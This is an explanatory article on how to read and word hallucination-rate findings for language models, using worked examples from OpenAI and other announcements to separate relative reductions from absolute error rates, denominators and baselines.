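# "Reduces hallucinations" and "rarely hallucinates": how to read and word hallucination-rate findings for language models

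## Two different claims about the same model

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write by predicting what text is likely to come next, and likely text can be fluent but wrong. Companies and researchers test how often models hallucinate and publish the result as a hallucination rate.

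These tests lead to two kinds of claim. "Reduces hallucinations" means that a new model produces fewer hallucinations than some earlier model did. "Rarely hallucinates" means that few of a model's answers contain an error. Both may be true of the same model, but either can be true without the other, and it is easy to read the first claim and remember it as the second.

### What counts as a hallucination

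In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, co-author of a study of poetry workshops with two community groups, asked Claude to summarise the paper. According to *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), the summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study did not look at memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication. A reader new to the subject could not have caught these errors from the summary alone, which had the confident tone of an abstract.

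Confidence is part of the definition of a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" would have been unhelpful, but it would not have hallucinated.

Definitions of hallucination differ somewhat in scope. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the word "confabulation", and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also applies the term to output that departs from the user's input or contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same conversation.

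Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use an example to show that whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. A model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries would count this as an error because it contradicts the passage, but someone who tests general knowledge would not, because it is true. Researchers on summarisation also count statements that the source document doesn't support, even if they are correct. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, however, a claim that nobody can evaluate is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination.

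A report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is incomplete unless it says which errors the testers were looking for. Liu and colleagues ask which errors such a claim covers and whether the improvement would carry over to other settings. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not combine their results into a single figure, partly because the sources defined hallucination in different ways.

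### From errors to a rate

A hallucination rate is always the number of errors divided by some total, because a count of errors means little by itself. A hundred errors is a very bad result in 200 answers but a very good one in a million.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models by asking them to classify microbes with invented names. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply for an unknown species, and the researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model classified a made-up microbe anyway. The models did so in 3,835 of 11,399 attempts, or 33.6%. This figure is an average over very different models, whose own rates ran from 0.5% to 92%, so it would be a poor guide to any one of them. It also comes from a test made entirely of trick questions. The researchers divided by attempts, while others divide by individual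 claims or some other total, and this choice can change the result a great deal.

An absolute hallucination rate is the share of cases in which a model hallucinates. "Rarely hallucinates" describes one absolute rate, while "reduces hallucinations" compares the new system's rate with a baseline, the rate of whatever came before it. There are two common ways to express the gap between the two rates.

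The simpler is to subtract. If the old model gets 20% of answers wrong and the new one 10%, the rate has fallen by 10 percentage points. The percentage point is the unit for a plain difference between two percentages, and it exists to prevent confusion with the other measure, the relative reduction, which gives the fall as a share of the old rate:

**relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate**

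In the same example, that is (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 50%, so "down 10 points" and "down 50%" describe the same change.

Medicine has long used this pair of measures. A glossary from the University of Nottingham gives the same formula for trials of treatments, with the rate among untreated patients as the baseline. The university's *RLO*, a short online lesson, applies it to an imaginary heart drug. Of 100 high-risk patients, 90 would have a heart attack within ten years without treatment, and 60 would with the drug. The drug lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, a relative reduction of one third. It is worth taking, even though most of the patients who take it still have a heart attack.

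*SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10* gives an example with a much lower starting rate, in which cases fall from 24 to 20 per 1,000 people. The relative reduction is 17%, about half that of the heart drug, but the absolute reduction is 0.4 percentage points, 1/75 of the heart drug's.

A relative figure without its baseline can also make two equal reductions look unequal. Content Manual's *writing about risk*, an Australian style guide, compares two invented pieces of health advice. In one, an apple a day cuts the risk of a heart attack by 40%. In the other, stir-fried broccoli twice a week cuts it from 0.5% to 0.3%. Both are 40% cuts, but the apple sounds far better because only the broccoli comes with absolute rates, which make its benefit look small. Readers can't tell how much the apple lowers the risk in absolute terms.

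### Four cases

Four invented models show that one claim can be true without the other. For each, the first figure is the share of the old model's answers that contain an error, and the second is the share for its successor on the same test.

| Old rate → new rate | Difference | Relative reduction | Does it reduce hallucinations? | Does it rarely hallucinate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% → 20% | 20 points | 50% | Yes, it halves them | No, one answer in five is wrong |
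| 2% → 1% | 1 point | 50% | Yes, it halves them | Fairly rarely, one answer in 100 |
| 1% → 0.9% | 0.1 points | 10% | Hardly | Yes, if 1% was already rare |
| 40% → 38% | 2 points | 5% | Hardly | No |

The advertisement "half as many hallucinations" would be accurate for both of the first two models, yet a user of the first encounters twenty times as many errors as a user of the second. A relative reduction depends only on the ratio between the new rate and the old one, so it doesn't show how high either rate is. Multiplying both of the second model's rates by twenty gives the first model's rates, and the reduction is still 50%.

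A reduction that is close to total, however, does support a claim of rarity. No rate can be above 100%, so a cut of 99% guarantees a rate of 1% or less on that test, whatever the baseline. A cut of 50% guarantees only a rate of 50% or less, so a cut of that size or smaller does not support the claim, and neither does "reduces" without a figure.

A low error rate doesn't imply an improvement either. The third model and its predecessor both rarely make errors, so there is almost no improvement to report. A model's error rate could even rise from its predecessor's 0.5% to 1%, and a reasonable person might still describe the model as rarely wrong.

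In the last case, the drop from 40% to 38% is the smallest relative improvement of the four. But it removes 20 errors per 1,000 answers, while going from 2% to 1% removes ten. Someone who cares about the total number of errors might therefore prefer the 5% relative cut to the 50% one. Relative and absolute reductions measure different things, and readers can calculate both from the two absolute rates.

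### What the two words leave open

Kalai and colleagues write that language models "rarely hallucinate on country capitals", which appear often in training text. The statement is plausible, but "rarely" doesn't specify a rate, so one reader may take it to mean one error in 50 and another may take it to mean one in 10,000. In the same article, they also note that various techniques have substantially reduced hallucination rates. These are separate claims, and it would be a mistake to combine them and conclude that models with those techniques rarely hallucinate in general.

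"Reduces" is no more precise about size, since it also covers the fall from 40% to 38%. It also leaves the cause open. Kalai and colleagues cut the number of wrong answers from four existing models without altering any of them, whereas a reader will probably assume that "reduces" means the new model knows more or guesses less. They had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. On a set of 4,326 factual questions, all four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because the check discarded some correct answers.

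Other reductions come from a setting or a search tool. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 produced fewer hallucinations "especially when reasoning", a mode in which the model works through a problem at length before replying. Many products look up relevant documents and have the model base its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In each case, the improvement applies to the model combined with the setting or tool, and a user who runs the same model with search switched off may not get it.

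Most news headlines have no room for the number or the cause. *New Google AI mode cuts hallucinations and gives faster responses* (Hall, 2026) makes the comparative claim. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), published the same month, described that model as "the least likely to hallucinate" according to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. That phrase ranks the model against others, though it sounds like a claim that errors are rare. If three models get 50%, 45% and 40% of a test's questions wrong, the third is the least likely to hallucinate.

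OpenAI's wording for GPT-5 was more careful than either headline. OpenAI claimed "significantly fewer hallucinations" and immediately admitted that "they still occur". This keeps readers from taking "fewer" to mean "none", but it doesn't specify how many remain.

### Who confuses them, and what it costs

Users who stop checking probably have the most to lose. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking altogether once AI is accurate enough, often enough. Suppose the old model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a careful user catches eight of them, leaving two. The new model gets only five wrong. If the user hears "far fewer hallucinations", takes it as "hardly any" and stops checking, all five errors stay in their work, more than twice as many as before, even though the model's error rate has halved.

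Courts are already cracking down on lawyers and people representing themselves who file documents with unchecked AI hallucinations, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). NIST warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

Buyers face the same confusion. A vendor might tell a firm that the new version of its chatbot, which will answer 10,000 of the firm's customers a month, halves hallucinations. If the rate fell from 2% to 1%, the firm should expect about 100 wrong answers a month, and a small team could perhaps deal with the complaints. If it fell from 40% to 20%, the firm should expect about 2,000. Buyers can also pay for hallucinations in work they commission. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare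 report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian provincial government. The report cited several nonexistent studies and attributed them to real researchers.

Journalists and policy writers spread the confusion to people who rely on their wording. A reporter who turns "cuts hallucinations" into "rarely hallucinates" has changed the finding, and a civil servant who copies the phrase into guidance may persuade a whole department that it needs fewer checks. Hallucinations have also caused problems for both professions directly. Axios mentions an AI reporter who lost a job over quotes that an AI had made up, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which hallucinations embarrassed governments when AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or semi-official documents.

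These incidents show what can happen when nobody catches a hallucination, but they aren't evidence that the people involved had mistaken a reduction for a low rate. Some may have been in a hurry. Axios also cites research in which service workers neglected to check AI output, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

To decide which of the two claims a finding supports, a reader should first find the baseline and work out the remaining rate, which is the new system's absolute rate after the improvement, because a halved rate can still be high. The reader should then check what the testers counted as an error, what they divided by, and which questions they asked, since a high rate on deliberately hard questions is not an everyday rate. The next step is to ask how certain the figure is and whether it is low enough to justify "rarely". Anyone reporting the finding should word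 the claim last, considering how readers will interpret it.

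## Working out how many errors remain

A reader can turn a claim such as "60% fewer errors" into a remaining rate in three steps:

1. Find the baseline, the old model's error rate on the same test.
2. Multiply it by one minus the relative reduction.
3. Divide 100 by the resulting percentage, to restate it as "about 1 in N".

The second step as a formula is:

**remaining rate = baseline × (1 − relative reduction)**

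Suppose the old model made errors in 15% of its answers and the new one makes 60% fewer. Then 40% of the errors remain, so the new error rate is 15% × 0.4 = 6%, or about 1 answer in 17. A common mistake is to multiply by 0.6 instead, which gives 9%, the share of answers the new model has fixed.

### A worked example: GPT-5

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a good practice case because the company published both the relative reductions and the rates behind them. It has since released several newer models, so readers can infer little about current products from these figures.

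OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), that with web search on, GPT-5's responses were "~45% less likely to contain a factual error" than those of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. When GPT-5 reasoned before replying, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of o3, an older reasoning model. Fortune (2025) repeated both percentages.

The rates are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a technical document that a company publishes alongside a model, with the model's test results. OpenAI gave the old and new models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. OpenAI's chart of the results includes the share of answers with at least one major error. In the table, gpt-5-main is the fast model that answered most questions, and gpt-5-thinking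 is the reasoning model.

| Old model → new model | Old rate | Remaining rate | Relative reduction | Answers that still had a major error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% | About 1 in 9 |
| o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% | About 1 in 21 |

So the model that was "45% less likely" to make a factual error still made a major one in about one answer in nine. Someone who asked ten questions a day of the kind OpenAI tested would have gone from about two answers with major errors a day to slightly more than one. With gpt-5-thinking, they would have had about one every two days.

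The announcement rounded 78% up to 80%. An 80% cut from o3's 22.0% leaves 4.4%, or 1 answer in 23 instead of 1 in 21. That difference hardly matters here, but rounding distorts the remaining error rate more as a reduction gets close to 100%. Rounding 98.6% up to 99% would hide more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

The announcement also omitted the word "major". The rates in the table exclude answers with only minor errors, so the share of answers with any factual error was at least as high and probably higher.

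Recalculating a reported reduction from the two rates can catch mistakes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reported that GPT-5's hallucination rate was "26% smaller than GPT-4o (11.6% vs 20.6%)", but a fall from 20.6% to 11.6% is a 44% reduction. The 26% belongs to a different measure in the same chart, the share of individual claims that were wrong, which fell from 12.9% to 9.6%. The comparison with o3 has the same problem. It pairs a 65% reduction in wrong claims with a fall from 22% to 4.8% of answers, which is a 78% reduction.

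### When the announcement has no baseline

In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reported "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It didn't give either model's error rate, so readers can't work out from the announcement alone how many errors remain.

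OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports error rates on these prompts, per claim and per response, but only in a chart, so anyone who needs the baseline has to read it off there. This baseline is for hard questions, since OpenAI chose prompts on which the model was most likely to hallucinate, and it warns that the results do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

Without the chart, a reader can still work out what a 52.5% reduction would leave from several possible baselines. The three here are invented:

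| If the old model got this share of claims wrong | The new model gets this share wrong | Which is about | Errors removed per 1,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 9.5% | 1 claim in 11 | 105 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1 claim in 42 | 26 |
| 1% | 0.48% | 1 claim in 210 | 5 |

The announcement is compatible with every row.

The 52.5% reduction can't be applied to a baseline from a different measurement, such as the 11.6% for gpt-5-main. The result, 5.5%, would be meaningless because the 11.6% is for a different model, counts answers instead of claims, and comes from representative prompts instead of deliberately hard ones.

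### Fewer errors or shorter answers

"Fewer hallucinated claims" could refer to a lower rate, meaning the share of claims that are wrong, or a lower count, meaning the total number of wrong claims. The count falls when answers get shorter, even if the model is no more accurate. Suppose an old model makes ten claims per answer, one of them wrong, and a new model makes five claims per answer and averages one wrong claim in every two answers. The new model produces 50% fewer hallucinated claims, but its error rate is still 10%.

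The GPT-5 chart has enough information to calculate both. OpenAI included the average number of correct claims per answer, which fell from 6.8 for GPT-4o to 5.9 for gpt-5-main. If 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were wrong, the other 87.1% were correct, so the number of wrong claims per answer was:

6.8 × 12.9 ÷ 87.1 ≈ 1.01

For gpt-5-main, the same calculation is:

5.9 × 9.6 ÷ 90.4 ≈ 0.63

The count of wrong claims therefore fell by about 38%, while the rate fell by 26%. The count fell further because gpt-5-main made fewer claims, about 6.5 per answer compared with 7.8. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the count fell by about 70% and the rate by 65%.

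Both measures are useful. People who read whole answers come across fewer errors when the answers are shorter, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular sentence needs the error rate.

The evidence about the length of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses is mixed. OpenAI describes them as "tighter and more to-the-point". In an example from the announcement, a user asks how to get a chatty coworker to stop talking, and the new model's reply has 30.2% fewer words than the old one's, but that is a single reply to a casual question. On HealthBench, a test made of health conversations, OpenAI found that the average response grew from 1,724 characters to 1,922. On a version of the test for clinicians, it grew from 2,285 to 2,775.

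The high-stakes prompts include medical ones, so shorter answers may not explain much of the 52.5%. The system card reports the percentage of claims that are wrong, so the figure may not be a count.

If the 52.5% reduction is in the number of errors, the change in the error rate depends heavily on the length of the answers. With 30% fewer claims, as the coworker example might suggest, the error rate would have fallen by only 32%, because 47.5 ÷ 70 is 68% of the old rate. With 11% more claims, in line with the growth in HealthBench responses, it would have fallen by 57%.

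### "Three times less likely" and "99.5% accurate"

Writers who say "three times less likely" usually mean "a third as likely", so the new rate is the baseline divided by three, a relative reduction of 67%. The phrase makes no sense if taken literally, because subtracting the old rate just once leaves zero.

OpenAI announced that gpt-5-thinking produced "about six times fewer" hallucinations than o3 on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of questions that call for long factual answers. In the system card, OpenAI wrote "over 5 times fewer factual errors". The two statements are compatible and differ less than they seem to. The first means that about a sixth (17%) of the old errors remain, and the second means that less than a fifth (20%) remain. If o3 had got 6% of its claims wrong, gpt-5-thinking would get about 1% wrong by the first statement and less than 1.2% by the second.

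Larger multiples exaggerate the difference even more. Going from "twice as few" errors to "three times fewer" removes another 17% of the original errors, but going from nine to ten times fewer removes only about 1%.

The same improvement can look tiny or huge depending on whether it is reported as accuracy or as errors. If a model goes from 99% to 99.5% accurate, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. An advertisement could truthfully call this "half the errors", although only five more answers in 1,000 are right. Subtracting both accuracy figures from 100 first avoids confusion.

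OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. An appendix gives the same result as a rise in the share of ChatGPT answers without errors, from 91.2% to 93.9%. Subtracting from 100 gives error rates of 8.8% and 6.1%, or about 1 answer in 11 and 1 in 16. Both "30% fewer errors" and "3% more accurate" fairly describe this change.

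Those figures are for models with a search tool. Without search, the share of answers without errors rose from 87.3% to 88.0%, so the error rate fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of less than 6%. Both rates are about 1 answer in 8, and a user with search switched off would probably not have noticed any difference.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors at avoiding factual errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Improvements of 2.7 and 0.7 percentage points could reasonably lead to either this description or that of a 30% reduction, though the two sound very different.

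### Combining reductions from successive releases

OpenAI often announces a new reduction with a new model, and readers may want to add these reductions up. In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported that the model reduced hallucination rates on high-stakes questions by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. GPT-5.5 Instant followed in May with its 52.5% reduction. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, again on medical, legal and financial prompts.

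Adding 26.8%, 52.5% and 68% gives a reduction of 147%, which is impossible. The correct method is to multiply the shares that remain after each step:

0.732 × 0.475 × 0.32 ≈ 0.11

This would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol makes 89% fewer errors than the models before GPT-5.3 Instant. But the multiplication is valid only if each reduction uses the same measure on the same test, and these don't. The May figure is for claims and the August figure is for whole responses. Error rates for claims and responses can fall by very different amounts even on the same set of answers. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the reduction was 26% for claims and 44% for responses.

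The baselines may not match either. For the March figures, OpenAI compared GPT-5.3 Instant with "prior models" without giving their rates, and its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations. In August the baseline was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had updated in May and June. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists the versions separately in its safety tests but refers only to "GPT-5.5 Instant" in the text on hallucinations. If the baseline was the original version, some of the 68% may be an improvement that users already had by July.

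An unchanged model can get a different score when a company repeats a test. In March, OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 54.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant. In May, after changing how it ran the test, OpenAI reported 47.9% for the same model, before adjusting for length. HealthBench covers more than hallucinations, but hallucination rates seem to change too. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking had a major error in 4.8% of its answers. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's December chart showed 7.3% for that model. Aigazine is a weak source, though its 8.8% figure for GPT-5.1 Thinking matches the one in OpenAI's appendix.

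OpenAI cautions in the disallowed-content section of its August system card that earlier scores are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change over time. The same reasoning applies to hallucination rates. If someone ran every model on the same questions with the same grader, readers could compare the first rate with the last without multiplying anything.

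### Choosing the baseline

A company can make the same model look more or less impressive by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose its 2023 model made errors in 40% of answers, last year's model in 12%, and the new one in 10%. The new model makes 75% fewer errors than the 2023 model but only 17% fewer than last year's. Both figures are accurate, but the first is of little use to customers who have stopped using the 2023 model. The best baseline is usually whatever the reader would otherwise be using. By that standard, it was reasonable to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it replaced as ChatGPT's default.

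A new model's immediate predecessor can still be a weak baseline if it was worse than the model before it. In Aigazine's figures, 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking had a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because part of the improvement over GPT-5.1 just reversed the earlier increase.

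When a company publishes several reductions, the largest tends to get the most attention. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations "by up to 26.8%", the highest of four results. The lowest was 9.6%, on user-flagged conversations without web search. If the error rate started at 10%, a 26.8% reduction would lower it to 7.3%, and a 9.6% reduction would lower it to 9.0%. OpenAI announced a 62% reduction on high-stakes prompts for GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default model for free users, but the reduction was only about 30% on the other two sets of prompts, according to the system card.

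The old and new systems should also have the same tools. GPT-5.1 Thinking without search made errors in 12.7% of answers, and GPT-5.2 Thinking with search made them in 6.1%. That is a 52% reduction, but search alone lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 8.8%. OpenAI didn't compare the systems this way, but a vendor that upgraded its model and added search at the same time easily could. Customers who already had search would then get much less than the advertised improvement.

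## What the errors are divided by

To calculate a hallucination rate, testers may divide the errors by all the claims a model made, all its answers, all the questions it received, or only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Testers who grade the same answers can therefore publish very different rates that are all correct.

Suppose a model receives ten questions. It declines two and answers the other eight, making five factual claims in each answer. Six answers are entirely correct, and two contain one false claim each. The model has made two errors, which is:

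- 5% of its 40 claims
- 20% of the ten questions
- 25% of the eight answers
- 50% of the four questions that it did not answer correctly

The model's maker would probably advertise the 5%, and a competitor would probably quote the 50%.

### Claims and whole answers

A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false. Calculating it requires splitting each answer into claims. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on questions that call for long answers, it had o3 list every factual claim relevant to the question. Other instances of o3 then used web browsing to check the claims in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

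A response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one counted error, so an answer with one false claim counts the same as an answer with nine.

The response-level rate is usually higher than the claim-level rate because an answer with many claims has many chances to go wrong. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect in OpenAI's December 2025 test, while 5.8% of its responses had a major error. OpenAI published these rates only as charts, but its text is consistent with both. The launch announcement reports errors in 6.1% of answers, close to the 5.8% above, and the system card reports a "<1% hallucination rate" with browsing in each of five areas, including law and finance.

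The system card doesn't say what that last rate is a share of, but in the GPT-5 system card OpenAI used "hallucination rate" for the share of claims. If it means the same here, a lawyer could wrongly take the figure to mean that fewer than one answer in 100 is bad. In Aigazine's figures, the response-level rate is about seven times the claim-level rate. At that ratio, a claim-level rate of 0.9% would correspond to a major error in about one answer in 15.

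The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement appears. GPT-5.2 Thinking's response-level rate was 34% lower than GPT-5.1 Thinking's, but its claim-level rate was about 47% lower, down from 1.5% in Aigazine's figures. GPT-5's reductions against older models were larger for responses than for claims, so neither unit always shows the larger improvement.

### Converting one rate into the other

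There is a standard formula for estimating a response-level rate from a claim-level rate. If an answer contains n claims, and each has the same chance p of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a fraction p of claims are false, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 5% of claims false and ten claims per answer, the formula gives 40%.

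The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in an answer makes others no more or less likely. Real errors are not independent. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the chart in the GPT-5 system card, has enough information to test the formula on four models. The two middle columns here are derived from it.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Claims per answer (derived) | Answers with an error, by the formula (derived) | Answers with a major error, as reported |
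| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The formula's results are three to six times the reported rates. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate. An answer with a slightly wrong date could therefore add to the first column but not to the last.

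The rest probably comes from clustering. Suppose 100 answers have ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5% however the false claims are distributed. If no answer has more than one, 50 answers contain an error, but if they are concentrated in as few answers as possible, only five do. Errors are likely to cluster, because a model that is unreliable on a topic will tend to get several things about it wrong. Long answers also contain more errors than short ones.

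For gpt-5-thinking, clustering alone can't plausibly explain the gap. The model made about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, and about five of those 100 answers had a major error. If all 34 wrong claims were in those five answers, each would have had about seven, which is nearly every claim in an average answer. So many of the 34 were probably minor errors in answers that the response-level rate doesn't count. The chart doesn't separate the effect of clustering from the effect of leaving out minor errors.

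The ratio between the rates isn't stable even for one model. When OpenAI retested gpt-5-thinking in December 2025, the response-level rate rose by half, to 7.3%, but the claim-level rate fell by three quarters, to 1.1%, according to Aigazine. The model may have changed a little, since OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, but a change in the test seems a better explanation for the rates moving in opposite directions.

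The grader may have begun to split answers more finely. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won two Nobel Prizes" can count as one false claim, since Curie was born in 1867, or as three claims, of which only the birth year is false. Counting three claims gives a much lower claim-level rate for the same sentence. It is therefore safer to look for a published response-level rate than to calculate one.

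### Errors over many answers

The same formula can estimate the chance of encountering at least one error over repeated use, with p as the response-level rate and n as the number of answers. If 1% of answers contain an error, that chance is 18% over 20 answers and 63% over 100. With GPT-5.2 Thinking's reported rate of 5.8% for major errors, the chance of encountering at least one major error passes 50% at the twelfth answer.

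Someone who wants a 90% chance of getting 100 answers without an error needs a model that is wrong in about 0.1% of answers, or roughly 1 in 950. That is probably much stricter than what most people have in mind when they hear "99% accurate".

Independence is doubtful here too. If one user in ten asks about obscure topics and gets errors in 10% of answers, while the other nine ask easy questions and get none, the average rate is still 1%. But after 100 answers each, only about 10% of users will have encountered an error, instead of the 63% the formula gives, and those users will have had about ten errors each, far more than the formula implies.

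The expected number of errors doesn't depend on whether the errors are independent. An error rate of 1% means an average of one bad answer per 100, whether the errors are spread out or bunched together. A company that has to budget for corrections can therefore multiply the error rate by the number of answers it expects.

### When the model declines to answer

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the model answers every question. A model can also abstain, by saying it doesn't know or declining to answer. Each question then has three possible outcomes (correct, wrong or abstained), and a model can make fewer errors without learning any new facts if it abstains on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

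OpenAI illustrated this with two of its small models in its article on why language models hallucinate. The models were tested without web access on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The last two rows are derived from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered correctly | 24% | 22% |
| Answered wrongly | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
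| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted (derived) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (derived) | 99% | 33% |

The newer model gave 65% fewer wrong answers, which is a big improvement for users who might have relied on them. But it also gave slightly fewer right answers. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half of the questions, and when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. Its error rate on the questions it attempted was only 29% lower than the older model's.

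The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking-nano answered 31% of all SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 40% for the larger gpt-5-thinking. But of the questions each model attempted, nano got about 74% wrong and gpt-5-thinking about 42%. The rankings differ because nano attempted far fewer questions and got only 11% of all questions right, compared with 55% for gpt-5-thinking.

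### Why models guess

OpenAI argues that models guess so much partly because most tests reward guessing. If a test counts only correct answers, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it says "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that admits it doesn't know. Developers want high scores, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

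OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than uncertainty and giving partial credit for appropriate expressions of doubt. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and declining earns nothing. A guess with probability q of being right is then worth q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q is above 50%. The birthday guess loses almost a full point on average. If a wrong answer lost three points, q would have to be above 75% for guessing to score better than declining.

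Some standardised exams for people have long used such penalties, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its more distinctive claim is that a few hallucination tests won't help much while hundreds of mainstream tests still reward guessing. That incentive is real, but OpenAI doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models it causes. OpenAI also attributes some hallucinations to arbitrary facts that rarely appear in training text, such as a pet's birthday, because models can't predict them from patterns.

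OpenAI says hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can always abstain. It adds that abstaining may be easier for a small model than for a large one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with some knowledge has to estimate how confident it should be.

Abstaining has drawbacks too. If a model declines half of its users' questions, they have to look elsewhere for answers, and the model might have answered some of those questions correctly. Whether gpt-5-thinking-mini is better than o4-mini depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For a drug dose, it is far worse. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses no points, o4-mini would do slightly better.

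How often a model abstains also depends on the instructions. When images were removed from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up answers more often than earlier models did. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts had strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", that a reply about the missing image would have broken.

### A hallucination rate with an unusual denominator

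*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Models answer from memory, without search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these groups:

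- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The net score, which they call the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct.

As a formula, the last one is:

**hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)**

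Correct answers don't appear anywhere in it. The rate describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, and it doesn't show how often that happens. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, a reader also needs the accuracy:

**share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)**

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on this test at the maximum reasoning setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported, based on this drop, that Astra "hallucinates half as much". Accuracy rose by four points.

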